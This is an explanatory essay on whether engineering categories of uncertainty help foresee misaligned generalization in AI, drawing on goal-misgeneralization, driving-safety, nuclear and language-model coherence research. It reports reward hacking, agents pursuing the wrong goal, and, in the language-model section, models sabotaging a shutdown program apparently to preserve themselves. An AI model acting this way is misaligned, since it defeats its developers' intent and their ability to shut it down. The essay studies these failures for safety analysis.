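# Whether reliability engineering's categories of uncertainty help predict misaligned generalization in AI systems

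## The three kinds of uncertainty and the two failures

Reliability engineers study how often built things fail, why they fail, and what would make them fail less. They work on bridges, nuclear reactors and, more recently, self-driving cars, and they sort what they don't know about these systems by its source. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that they treat as chance, such as the strength of the wind on a given day. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that they are aware of, such as a failure rate nobody has measured well. Some engineers add ontological uncertainty, which covers things that matter to the system but that nobody has thought to consider.

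Misaligned generalization happens when software that learns from data does well after training, then extends its behaviour to new situations in ways its developers never intended. The developers clearly lacked some piece of knowledge, so these categories seem relevant. It is much less clear whether calling the gap epistemic or ontological would have helped anybody foresee the failure, or whether the label only fits once the failure is on record.

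### Two planets, then a third

The clearest definitions of the three categories come from the car industry. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) explain all three using a toy universe that contains only two planets. Each planet has uniform density, so a physicist can treat it as a point mass. Anyone who knows the planets' starting positions and velocities can then use Newton's laws to calculate where both will be at any later time, so this model involves no uncertainty.

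Someone else could model the same universe by ignoring the laws and repeatedly recording where the planets are. With enough records, this person can estimate the probability of finding a planet in any given region of space. In this model, a planet's current position is a matter of chance. This is aleatory uncertainty, which a probability distribution describes and which further study can't remove as long as the model stays the same. The chance comes from the modeller's choice, since the planets still move exactly as they did before. That choice can be sensible. Gansch and Adee suggest using the equations to plot a satellite's path and the probabilities to estimate the risk of a meteor impact.

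If the planets are instead lumpy, with uneven surfaces and irregularly distributed mass, Newton's laws still hold, but the point-mass equations are slightly wrong. A better calculation would add up the pull of every part of each planet, but the modeller may not know where the mass lies. This is epistemic uncertainty. The modeller knows what information is missing and what measurement would supply it. The record-keeper also faces epistemic uncertainty, because probabilities estimated from a limited number of sightings will be somewhat off, and more sightings reduce the error.

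Finally, ontological uncertainty concerns things that the models leave out entirely. Suppose there is a third planet that nobody suspected. All past observations fitted two planets, and then one day the orbits depart from what both models predict. Measuring the masses of the two known planets more precisely won't help. Somebody has to rebuild the models with a third body in them. Until the strange observation arrives, the modellers have not assigned the third planet any probability, even a low one, because it does not appear in their models.

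Gansch and Adee admit that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurry. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is and ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct, and they suggest that surprise at new behaviour distinguishes the two. They measure surprise with conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of information about the real system that the model leaves out. This measure is of limited use for prediction, because calculating it requires probabilities for the states of the real system, including states nobody has imagined. It is therefore unlikely to register the third planet until that planet has disturbed the orbits.

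### Where the categories come from

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power, where analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to combine the probabilities of many small failures into an estimate of how often a plant would suffer a serious accident. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) traces the current scheme to Vesely and Rasmuson, who in the 1980s distinguished physical variability from knowledge uncertainty. They then divided knowledge uncertainty into uncertainty about a model's parameters, about which model to use, and about whether the model is complete.

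The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses that division. Its handbook, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), treats the random occurrence of component failures as aleatory and nearly everything else as epistemic. A failure rate estimated from a handful of rare events is a parameter uncertainty. The behaviour of a coolant pump's seals after cooling stops is a model uncertainty, because experts disagree about how to represent it. Completeness uncertainty covers whatever the assessment omits. Some omissions are deliberate, as when a plant has no earthquake analysis, and for these the handbook recommends pessimistic calculations that set an upper limit on the missing risk. Analysts can't calculate a limit for omissions nobody has recognised, so for those the handbook relies on other protections,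 such as safety margins.

The nuclear tradition, in other words, already had a place for the unsuspected third planet, and filed it under epistemic. Gansch and Adee made it a category of its own because they thought it called for a different remedy. That is a practical reason for a category, and it invites a practical test. (The word itself needs some care. Bensi and colleagues note that writers in other fields have used "ontological" to mean aleatory.)

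A small calculation from structural engineering shows what the sorting does to an actual number. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Both quantities vary in a bell curve. Resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, load a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The probability of failure is then

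P = Φ(−(50 − 20) / √(10² + 4²)) ≈ 0.0027,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. That is about one failure in 370, and it reflects aleatory uncertainty alone. But engineers estimate those means and deviations from limited data. If the true mean load were 25, the same formula would give about one failure in 100. Once the engineers admit that they don't know the mean exactly, they no longer have one failure probability. They have a range of them, and the width of the range is epistemic. The formula has no term for a flood that washes out the foundations. If the engineers never considered floods, neither the probability nor the range around it will be any larger on that account.

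### The same uncertainty in a different category

Li and colleagues describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. The two-planet universe doesn't fit this division neatly, because nothing about the planets was random until somebody chose to model them with probabilities.

The best-known statement of the problem is a 2009 paper by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, "Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?" They write, as quoted in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), that the two concepts "only make unambiguous sense" inside a chosen model of analysis. The same uncertainty may move from one category to the other when the model changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example from machine learning, where people usually write "aleatoric". Suppose a program has to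 sort objects into two classes using a single measurement, and the classes overlap on that measurement. In the region of overlap, even the best possible program can only give odds, so the uncertainty is aleatory. Adding a second measurement may separate the classes completely, in which case the apparent chance was due to missing information. But a program with two measurements needs more data to learn the boundary, so its epistemic uncertainty goes up.

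The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, an expert panel's review of how to estimate seismic hazard, compares two ways of modelling a site in the eastern United States. Analysts can treat earthquakes as arriving at random at a steady average rate, or they can model an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain position, orientation and state of stress. Since nobody knows much about those faults, both models give about the same average hazard, but far more of the uncertainty counts as epistemic in the fault model. This difference changes the median hazard across the range of epistemic uncertainty, which some engineers use to design buildings. Their designs therefore depend on a choice between two equally defensible models.

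The panel's other example is a coin flip. Before the flip, the uncertainty about heads or tails is aleatory. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the uncertainty is epistemic, because there is now a fact to know. A sensible gambler offers the same odds at both moments, so the change of category does not change the right decision.

The categories can still be useful, but we can't say whether an uncertainty was epistemic without specifying a model. In machine learning, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) finds existing discussions incoherent and attributes this to using two categories to cover more than two distinct quantities. Researchers also disagree about what "reducible" means. PNNL, a US national laboratory, reports practitioners' view that ambiguity about the categories doesn't matter if it makes no difference to any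 decision. It is reasonable to apply that view to AI.

### Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

Two kinds of failure recur when trained systems do what nobody wanted. Both are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a program tries things, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moves around a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It receives a positive reward for a correct visit and a negative reward for a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the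 anti-expert too and kept receiving negative rewards, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Here the two goals were "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow your partner", which earned the same reward as long as the partner was an expert. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean that the system's behaviour can be described as doing some task well. They make no claim about desires inside the network. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which separates goal misgeneralization from breakdown. An example of breakdown came when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that is stuck or acts at random usually ends with a reward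 of 0 or 1, but the agent that skilfully followed the anti-expert ended with a large negative reward, so here competence made the result worse.

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores highly on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose that, in an invented variation on the same game, the developers award one point for each contact with the first sphere and forget to stop after the first contact. An agent that keeps stepping on and off that sphere will outscore an agent that completes the route. This can happen without any change to the partner or the world. Training strengthens the behaviour because it earns reward. The fault lies in the proxy reward, the measurable score that stands in for what the developers want. Shah and colleagues call this family of failures specification gaming, because the designers' specification has a flaw they did not foresee.

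One way to tell the two failures apart is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. The agent that follows the anti-expert scores very badly, because its reward was correct and would have discouraged the behaviour if training had included an anti-expert. The agent that hops on and off the first sphere scores very well, and more training on the same reward would only make it better at hopping. A developer who confuses the two failures may therefore add more varied training situations when the reward needs fixing, or the other way round.

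### Whose uncertainty

The definitions so far don't say whose uncertainty they describe, which causes a good deal of confusion in discussions of AI. When Gansch and Adee write "epistemic uncertainty", they explicitly mean the uncertainty of the organisation that develops the car, which lies in its engineers' ideas and the models they have written down. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the same term for the uncertainty of the learning algorithm, which has not seen enough data to settle on the best rule.

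Here, a system's uncertainty means something we can read from its outputs, such as how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers. Its developers may also be uncertain about how the system will behave. Either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate confident failure with an image-recognition network that mislabelled one test picture as a typewriter keyboard with 83 percent certainty and another as a stone wall with 88 percent. Conversely, a program that predicts fair coin flips should always answer fifty-fifty, and its developers fully understand why.

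The sphere-visiting agent probably belongs with the confident failures. It kept following the anti-expert's path, and the probabilities it gave to its possible moves might well have shown no hesitation. Its developers could not have told from its training performance which of two goals it had learned. The uncertainty that mattered was therefore theirs, and an alarm that measured only the agent's uncertainty might not have gone off.

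*Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* distinguishes the uncertainty inside a chatbot's model from the uncertainty that its text expresses. Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences between answers, and this training shapes their use of phrases like "I'm not entirely sure." Such phrases don't necessarily reflect the probabilities inside the model, let alone what the developers know, though a reader may take them for sincere reports of doubt.

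A standard way to measure a learned system's epistemic uncertainty is to train several systems and see whether they agree. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an idealised version, which keeps every rule that fits all the training data and applies each one to a new input. If all the rules give the same answer, the data determine it; otherwise, the answer remains uncertain. Nobody can list every rule that a large neural network might learn, so developers train a handful of networks, usually from different random starting points, and measure how much their answers differ, which is called ensemble disagreement.

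This looks promising for goal misgeneralization, because Shah and colleagues describe the failure in nearly the same terms. It can arise when two versions of a network do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which version developers get depends partly on luck, such as the random starting point, and partly on the built-in tendencies of the network and the training method. If the outcome is mostly luck, an ensemble should contain some of each version, so its members should disagree. But if those tendencies favor following the partner, every member may learn to do so, and the members will then all agree on the wrong behavior.

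A drawing by Hüllermeier and Waegeman shows how low disagreement among models can mislead. A program must learn which points on a page belong to a class, and it may only use rectangles with upright sides. Every such rectangle that fits the data puts one new point inside the class and another outside it. If the program may also use tilted rectangles, the ones that fit the same data disagree about both points. The earlier agreement came from the narrow choice of shapes. Low disagreement can therefore mean that the data settled the question or that all the models share an assumption, and measuring the disagreement doesn't show which.

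Developers also have to measure disagreement on particular inputs. With an expert bot in the world, agents that follow the partner and agents that seek the right order take the same path, so their disagreement is close to zero. To see them behave differently, a developer has to think of testing with an anti-expert, but a developer who thinks of that has already found most of the problem.

### Three questions for each failure

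The categories help with a given AI failure to the extent that the answers to these questions are yes:

1. Could the developers have placed the failure in one category beforehand?
2. Does that category bring a measurement that would have risen in advance?
3. Would the remedy that the category recommends have worked?

Classifying the uncertainty beforehand matters because, after an accident, nearly anything that nobody foresaw can be called ontological uncertainty, and a category that includes every surprise doesn't help predict any of them. Gansch and Adee recommend addressing epistemic uncertainty by making further observations and refining the existing model, and ontological uncertainty by studying the world in which the system will operate more thoroughly and extending the model.

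The answers can differ, as another of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows. An agent in a simple grid world earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points, but each one destroyed a monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were therefore useful. They then ran it for 200 steps. After the agent had destroyed every monster, as it often did, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples.

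The remedy for epistemic uncertainty worked here. Agents that trained on episodes of 100 steps met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents that had trained on the full 200. Classifying the failure beforehand is harder, because the category depends on what the developer had considered. A developer who knew that the real episodes would run longer, and wondered what the agent would do once the monsters were gone, could have called the gap epistemic, but the same gap was ontological for a developer who had never pictured the grid without monsters. An ensemble of agents trained on 25 steps might have disagreed about whether to fetch another shield on a grid without monsters, but only if someone had tested them on one.

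## How a driving-safety analysis uses the three kinds

Gansch and Adee wrote their paper at Bosch, a maker of car parts. The usual method of safety analysis, fault tree analysis, fits self-driving cars badly. It starts from an accident and works backwards through its possible causes. Suppose a car can't stop if its brake pedal sensor fails, or if both of its hydraulic circuits fail. Engineers break down each failure until they reach parts whose failure rates they can look up, and then combine the rates. If each circuit fails on one trip in 10,000, and the two fail independently, both fail on one trip in 100 million.

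A self-driving car can hurt someone even when every part works as its makers specified. ISO 21448, the standard for this kind of hazard (ISO, 2022), gives the example of a car on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, so the car behind may hit it. The camera, computer and brakes had no faults. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics and assumes that a car without faults is safe.

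A fault tree can't easily represent the misread sign. Its basic events are failures, so it leaves out the ordinary performance of a working camera. Its links are also all-or-nothing, whereas low sun only makes a misreading more likely. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that other engineers have added probabilities to the links, but find these extensions too limited for a system with so many uncertain relationships.

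### A table for cars, pedestrians and everything else

In place of the tree, Gansch and Adee use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities and a table gives the probabilities of each quantity given the ones that influence it. Their example has two nodes. One is the object in front of the camera, and the other is what the recognition software makes of it. The developers built the software for a world of cars and pedestrians, but they suspect that the road holds other things, so they give the first node a third state called "unknown". They put the chance of meeting a car at 0.6, a pedestrian at 0.3 and something unknown at 0.1. The second node has this table:

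| Object present | None | Car or pedestrian | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Pedestrian | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.9 |
| Unknown | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

(The last row adds up to 0.9 instead of 1, presumably through a misprint, which makes little difference below.)

The split between 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 represents aleatory uncertainty about what the car happens to meet. The "car or pedestrian" column represents epistemic uncertainty. It holds probability that the developers can't divide between the two labels because they don't know the software's performance well enough. The software itself never answers "car or pedestrian". The column uses evidence theory, a relative of probability theory that lets an analyst assign weight to a group of outcomes without splitting it among them. When a pedestrian is present, the chance that the software reports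 a car is between 0.005 and 0.055, depending on how much of the undivided weight belongs to that answer. More testing would narrow that range. The "unknown" row represents ontological uncertainty.

In the table, the software overlooks 4.5 percent of cars and pedestrians and 70 percent of unknown objects, which make up a tenth of what it meets. Overall, it therefore overlooks (0.9 × 0.045) + (0.1 × 0.7), or about 11 percent of objects, and nearly two-thirds of those it overlooks are unknown ones. A team that worked only on recognising pedestrians better would be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

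That conclusion depends heavily on the 0.1, which is an illustrative number not based on data. If unknown objects made up 1 percent of encounters instead of 10, they would account for only about 14 percent of the overlooked objects. It is also debatable whether the row still represents ontological uncertainty, because developers who write "unknown, 0.1" already know that their list is incomplete. Recognising that gap is progress, but the row covers only unknown objects. The table does not cover a pedestrian whom the software recognises correctly but who then does something the planning software does not account for.

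The method also becomes laborious as the network grows. A node with five causes, each with three possible states, needs a table of 243 rows. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer tried a larger network in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023), using real data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Two experts drew a network of seven nodes that linked weather, road condition, lighting, reflections and obstructed views to whether the system missed an object. The researchers then filled in the tables by counting cases in about 20,000 records, mostly from highways near Stuttgart. The system detected objects better close to the car and missed slightly more of them in front and on the right. But the network included only triggering conditions that the experts could already name, so the study didn't test the hardest part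 of the earlier example on real data.

### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Gansch and Adee sort responses to uncertainty into four groups. Prevention means avoiding it, for example by keeping the design simple or restricting where the car may drive. Removal means learning more, through analysis during development or by observing cars after release. Tolerance means building a car that stays safe despite the uncertainty, with overlapping sensors or software that detects when its own output is uncertain. Forecasting means estimating how much uncertainty is left and how often it will matter, so the company can decide whether to release the car. They would try prevention first, because it makes the other three unnecessary.

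Gansch and Adee think tolerance is weak against ontological uncertainty, since developers can only build in what they know. A team adds radar to a camera because it knows that fog blinds cameras, but it can't know which sensor would help with a problem nobody has imagined. Gansch and Adee therefore prefer removal during use, in which the company monitors its cars on the road and extends its models when something new turns up. However, a car has to encounter the new thing before the company can respond. They also say that prevention and removal will never be enough on an open road and that tolerance has to cope with unforeseen scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with their view that tolerance is weak against ontological uncertainty.

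### Limits on what nobody has seen

Engineers can forecast failures that haven't happened yet by using a clean test record to put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a car completes n trips without a failure, and each trip independently has the same chance p of failure. The probability of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 1,000 trips without a failure, the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. They don't need a list of possible failures, because the record would have included failures of any kind.

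Car makers use this sort of reasoning to decide how far to drive their test cars. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from ISO 21448 in which an emergency braking system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people caused one such collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), the test cars would have to cover about three million kilometres without braking needlessly. For more automated cars, the same approach requires distances that are not feasible to drive. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposals for shortening the tests and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

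A different calculation, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a type nobody has recorded. It equals the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If engineers log 1,000 objects on the road and 12 types appear only once, the estimate is 1.2 percent. The reasoning is that 12 of the 1,000 objects would each have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. The estimate doesn't show what the unseen types are or whether they are dangerous. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort, because more types will appear only once if they log deer and elk separately than if they log both as "animal".

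Even a good estimate may show a risk that is hard to reduce. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that hazards may be spread over so many rare events that no company can afford to find enough of them. If there were 100,000 different hazards, each appearing on one trip in ten million, together they would affect about 1 percent of trips. A team that found and fixed 100 of them would remove a thousandth of the problem.

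Both calculations assume that future cases will come from the same source as past ones. A new city or a software update can break that assumption for a car. For misaligned generalization, the assumption fails almost by definition, since the failures occur in situations unlike those in training. The sphere-visiting agent, for example, learned to follow its partner. Suppose its developers had checked 1,000 episodes with the expert bot and found no failures. The first calculation would have put the failure rate below 0.3 percent. The Good-Turing estimate for new types of partner would have been zero, because the developers had seen one type 1,000 times and no type exactly once. Both estimates would have been reasonable as long as every partner was an expert, but useless once the agent was paired with the anti-expert.

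### How two industries treat the unseen

Nuclear analysts classify such gaps as completeness uncertainty, and only safety margins and similar protections cover the gaps they haven't recognised. Drouin and colleagues note that risk assessments typically omit the effects of ageing and of how the plant's organisation works, because analysts either haven't recognised these effects or don't agree on how to model them. The handbook also recommends monitoring plants and correcting problems as they appear.

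ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers must evaluate known hazardous scenarios one by one and modify the car where necessary. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is acceptable "with sufficient confidence". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating this risk. Before release, developers must also plan how they will monitor the cars in use.

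The driving standard calls for statistical evidence about unknown hazards, while the nuclear handbook handles unrecognised ones without a calculated limit. This is probably because a fleet of test cars can encounter many unlisted situations in a year, whereas nobody can run thousands of reactors to see which ones fail.

An unknown scenario also doesn't always involve ontological uncertainty. One of the standard's methods is to vary a scenario's features, systematically or at random. This may reveal an untried and dangerous combination of fog, low sun and a white trailer, even though all three were on the developers' list. Trying more combinations won't reveal a danger that depends on a feature missing from the list.

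### Whether the predictions improved

The most relevant evidence comes from NASA, and all of it is retrospective. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compared the results of risk models with what later happened. Just before the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, on which *Challenger* broke apart, the risk of losing a crew was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted. They found a similar gap in nuclear power, where there were three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000, against a predicted rate of one in 20,000. Three accidents is a small sample, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4 percent. By their count, two of the three had causes outside the original analysis.

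These figures show that lists of known causes leave out a lot of risk, but they don't show that sorting uncertainty into categories would have helped. Benjamin and colleagues classify both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated risks, not unknown ones. Engineers knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Further testing could have reduced these epistemic gaps, but earlier successes had made people overconfident. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

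The crude calculation from a clean record would have done rather well here. After 24 safe flights, 3/n is still 12.5 percent. Benjamin and colleagues report a retrospective estimate of about one in 12 for the first flight. A 1982 assessment based on engineering judgement had put the risk between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The calculation could not have identified the seals, but it would have shown that 24 successes were far too few to support the 1982 assessment.

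Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose adding a branch for unknown causes to the fault tree itself. If P_K is the probability of failure from known causes and P_T is the probability from any cause, then the unknown branch gets

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

With a known risk of 0.1 and a total of 0.3, the unknown causes contribute about 0.22. The total comes from experience with similar machines. For example, even mature rockets have failed on about one launch in 200, so there is little reason to expect a new design to do much better, whatever its fault tree implies. If similar machines have a record, the unknown branch has a firmer basis than the 0.1 has in the driving example. Everett and Dezfuli demonstrate the method on invented numbers and don't test whether it forecasts better.

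None of these works compares the predictions of engineers who used the categories with those of engineers who didn't. On this evidence, the categories mainly help a team decide which gaps to close by testing, which to watch for after release and which to cover with a safety margin.

### An early proposal for machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied this idea to machine learning, defining safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the average harm expected when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing them. Ordinary training minimizes a program's average error on its training examples, which addresses only risk. Varshney pointed out that these examples may come from a different source than the cases the program handles later, and that where examples are scarce,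 the program's answers depend on the built-in tendencies of the learning method.

Varshney then matched four strategies from older engineering fields to machine learning. The first is to build interpretable models and remove inputs that don't cause the outcome. The second is to plan for the worst plausible source of data instead of the average one. The third is to let a program pass a case to a person instead of answering, and the fourth is to add safeguards such as public audits. Varshney also identified a weakness in the third strategy. Programs usually pass on a case when it lies close to the boundary between two answers, but distance from that boundary means little when the case is far from any training example. Varshney therefore recommended sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person.

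Removing inputs that don't cause the outcome would have worked on the sphere-visiting agent, since an agent that can't see its partner can't follow it. The agent would then have had to find the right order from rewards alone, which is harder. Its developers would also have needed to realise, before training, that the partner's path could differ from the rewarded one.

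## Random and consistent errors in language models

The agent that followed the anti-expert kept making the same mistake, but language models are often less predictable. They generate text in small pieces called tokens, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then usually picking one at random according to those probabilities. Someone who asks the same question twice can therefore get one harmless answer and one harmful one. This looks like aleatory uncertainty. If misaligned behaviour were mostly of this kind, developers could treat it as engineers treat a part that fails occasionally, by measuring the failure rate and adding redundancy.

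Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that an AI could go wrong by pursuing no consistent goal, as people often do, and called such behaviour "a hot mess". Many fears about advanced AI instead involve a system that consistently pursues one wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

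error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, so it reflects mistakes the model repeats. Variance is how much the answers vary around their average.

Suppose two coding agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and each succeeds on 60 percent of its attempts. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four. The erratic agent fails every task 40 percent of the time. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is 1. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its average squared error on that task is

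(1 − p)² + p(1 − p),

where the first term is bias squared and the second is variance. For the erratic agent, p is 0.6 on every task, so the error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. For the steady agent, p is always 1 or 0, so the variance is zero and the whole 0.40 is bias squared. Hägele and colleagues use the term error-incoherence for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 60 percent for the erratic agent and zero for the steady one.

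The two agents need different remedies. If a test can show when an attempt has failed, the erratic agent can try each task three times. If the attempts are independent, all three will fail only about 6 percent of the time (0.4³). Retrying doesn't help the steady agent, because it will fail the same four tasks every time.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3, a family of downloadable models from Alibaba. All can reason at length before answering. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to a plan to disconnect it. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same unchanged model. For the coding tasks, they applied the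 squared-error formula above to each automatic check of the repaired software. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on the logarithms of probabilities.

In every setting, variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two groups. Errors were more scattered among the longer answers, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

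This doesn't quite show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link between length and scatter could come from the questions rather than the models. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, whereas a long argument can make a plausible case for more. When Hägele and colleagues used the models' settings to give them more room to reason, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which also counts against the simple view that more reasoning makes errors more random.

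The researchers averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. As an engineer would expect from redundancy, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, while the bias did not change. They warn that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't return to the starting point and try again.

Some answers to safety questions also varied. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues picked this example for its unusually high variance, but it shows that a model's stated position on a safety question can be close to random.

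Even then, the scatter may not be pure chance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which models sometimes sabotaged a program that was about to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. Other researchers later found that most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. The models had probably been interpreting an ambiguous instruction in different ways. More information removed most of what had looked like chance, just as a second measurement can separate two classes that overlap on the first.

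### A score that rises as a model improves

The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors became more random, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same trend there, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. In another experiment, the researchers trained tiny networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance.

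Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but causes a meltdown because it gets distracted by French poetry.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that "incoherence" suggests a muddled mind, whereas the score measures only the share of error that comes from variance. A model that hardly ever errs can score close to 100 percent if its few errors are random. For the erratic agent, variance divided by error is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, where p is its success rate. If its failure rate on each task falls from 40 to 10 percent, its error-incoherence rises from 60 to 90 percent, even though it has become more dependable.

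Graham and colleagues found a similar problem in the version that Hägele and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. When a model's most common answer is correct, the formula counts all its errors as variance, however rare they are. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right one once, scores only 0.125.

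The same thing happens over a whole test, where the incoherence score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to that question, divided by the number of wrong answers. If a small model answers ten questions ten times each, always gets four of them wrong in the same way, and makes ten stray mistakes on the rest, its score is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. If a larger model gets all ten questions right apart from five stray mistakes, its score is 5 out of 5, or 100 percent, which is five times as high even though it made half as many stray mistakes.

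Graham and colleagues then re-scored the original data in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. By all four measures, the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models were more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. So larger models probably don't become more erratic. Their consistent errors fall faster than their random ones, and random errors become a larger share of a smaller total. Sohl-Dickstein, replying to RobertM, said that the original score had only ever measured this share.

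The flaw in the score can't easily explain the result for length. Models are less accurate on the questions that take them longer, and lower accuracy would tend to push the score down, but the score went up.

RobertM also argued that a lack of ability differs from a lack of inclination. For example, a tiny network that misses the lowest point of a surface isn't trying to reach some other point. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction unclear and replied that measured trends are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments. But the distinction matters for interpreting bias, because a model that always misremembers a chemical formula and one that always hides evidence of its mistakes both have high bias, though only the second has anything like a wrong goal.

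Another of the paper's authors, in a reply on the same discussion page, accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The author preferred "cross-sample error-consistency", which is more accurate.

### Newer models

The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. Graham and colleagues tested some of the newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they looked for contradictions among a model's answers and did not separate random error from consistent error. They wrote 175 short questions that have either a clear answer or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions.

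The 16 ordinary models rarely contradicted themselves. They averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and each model gave a single position on between 71 and 94 percent of the questions. The exceptions were models that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, chosen dataset. One was a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on examples of insecure computer code. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible answers. The original GPT-4.1 gave the same answer every time.

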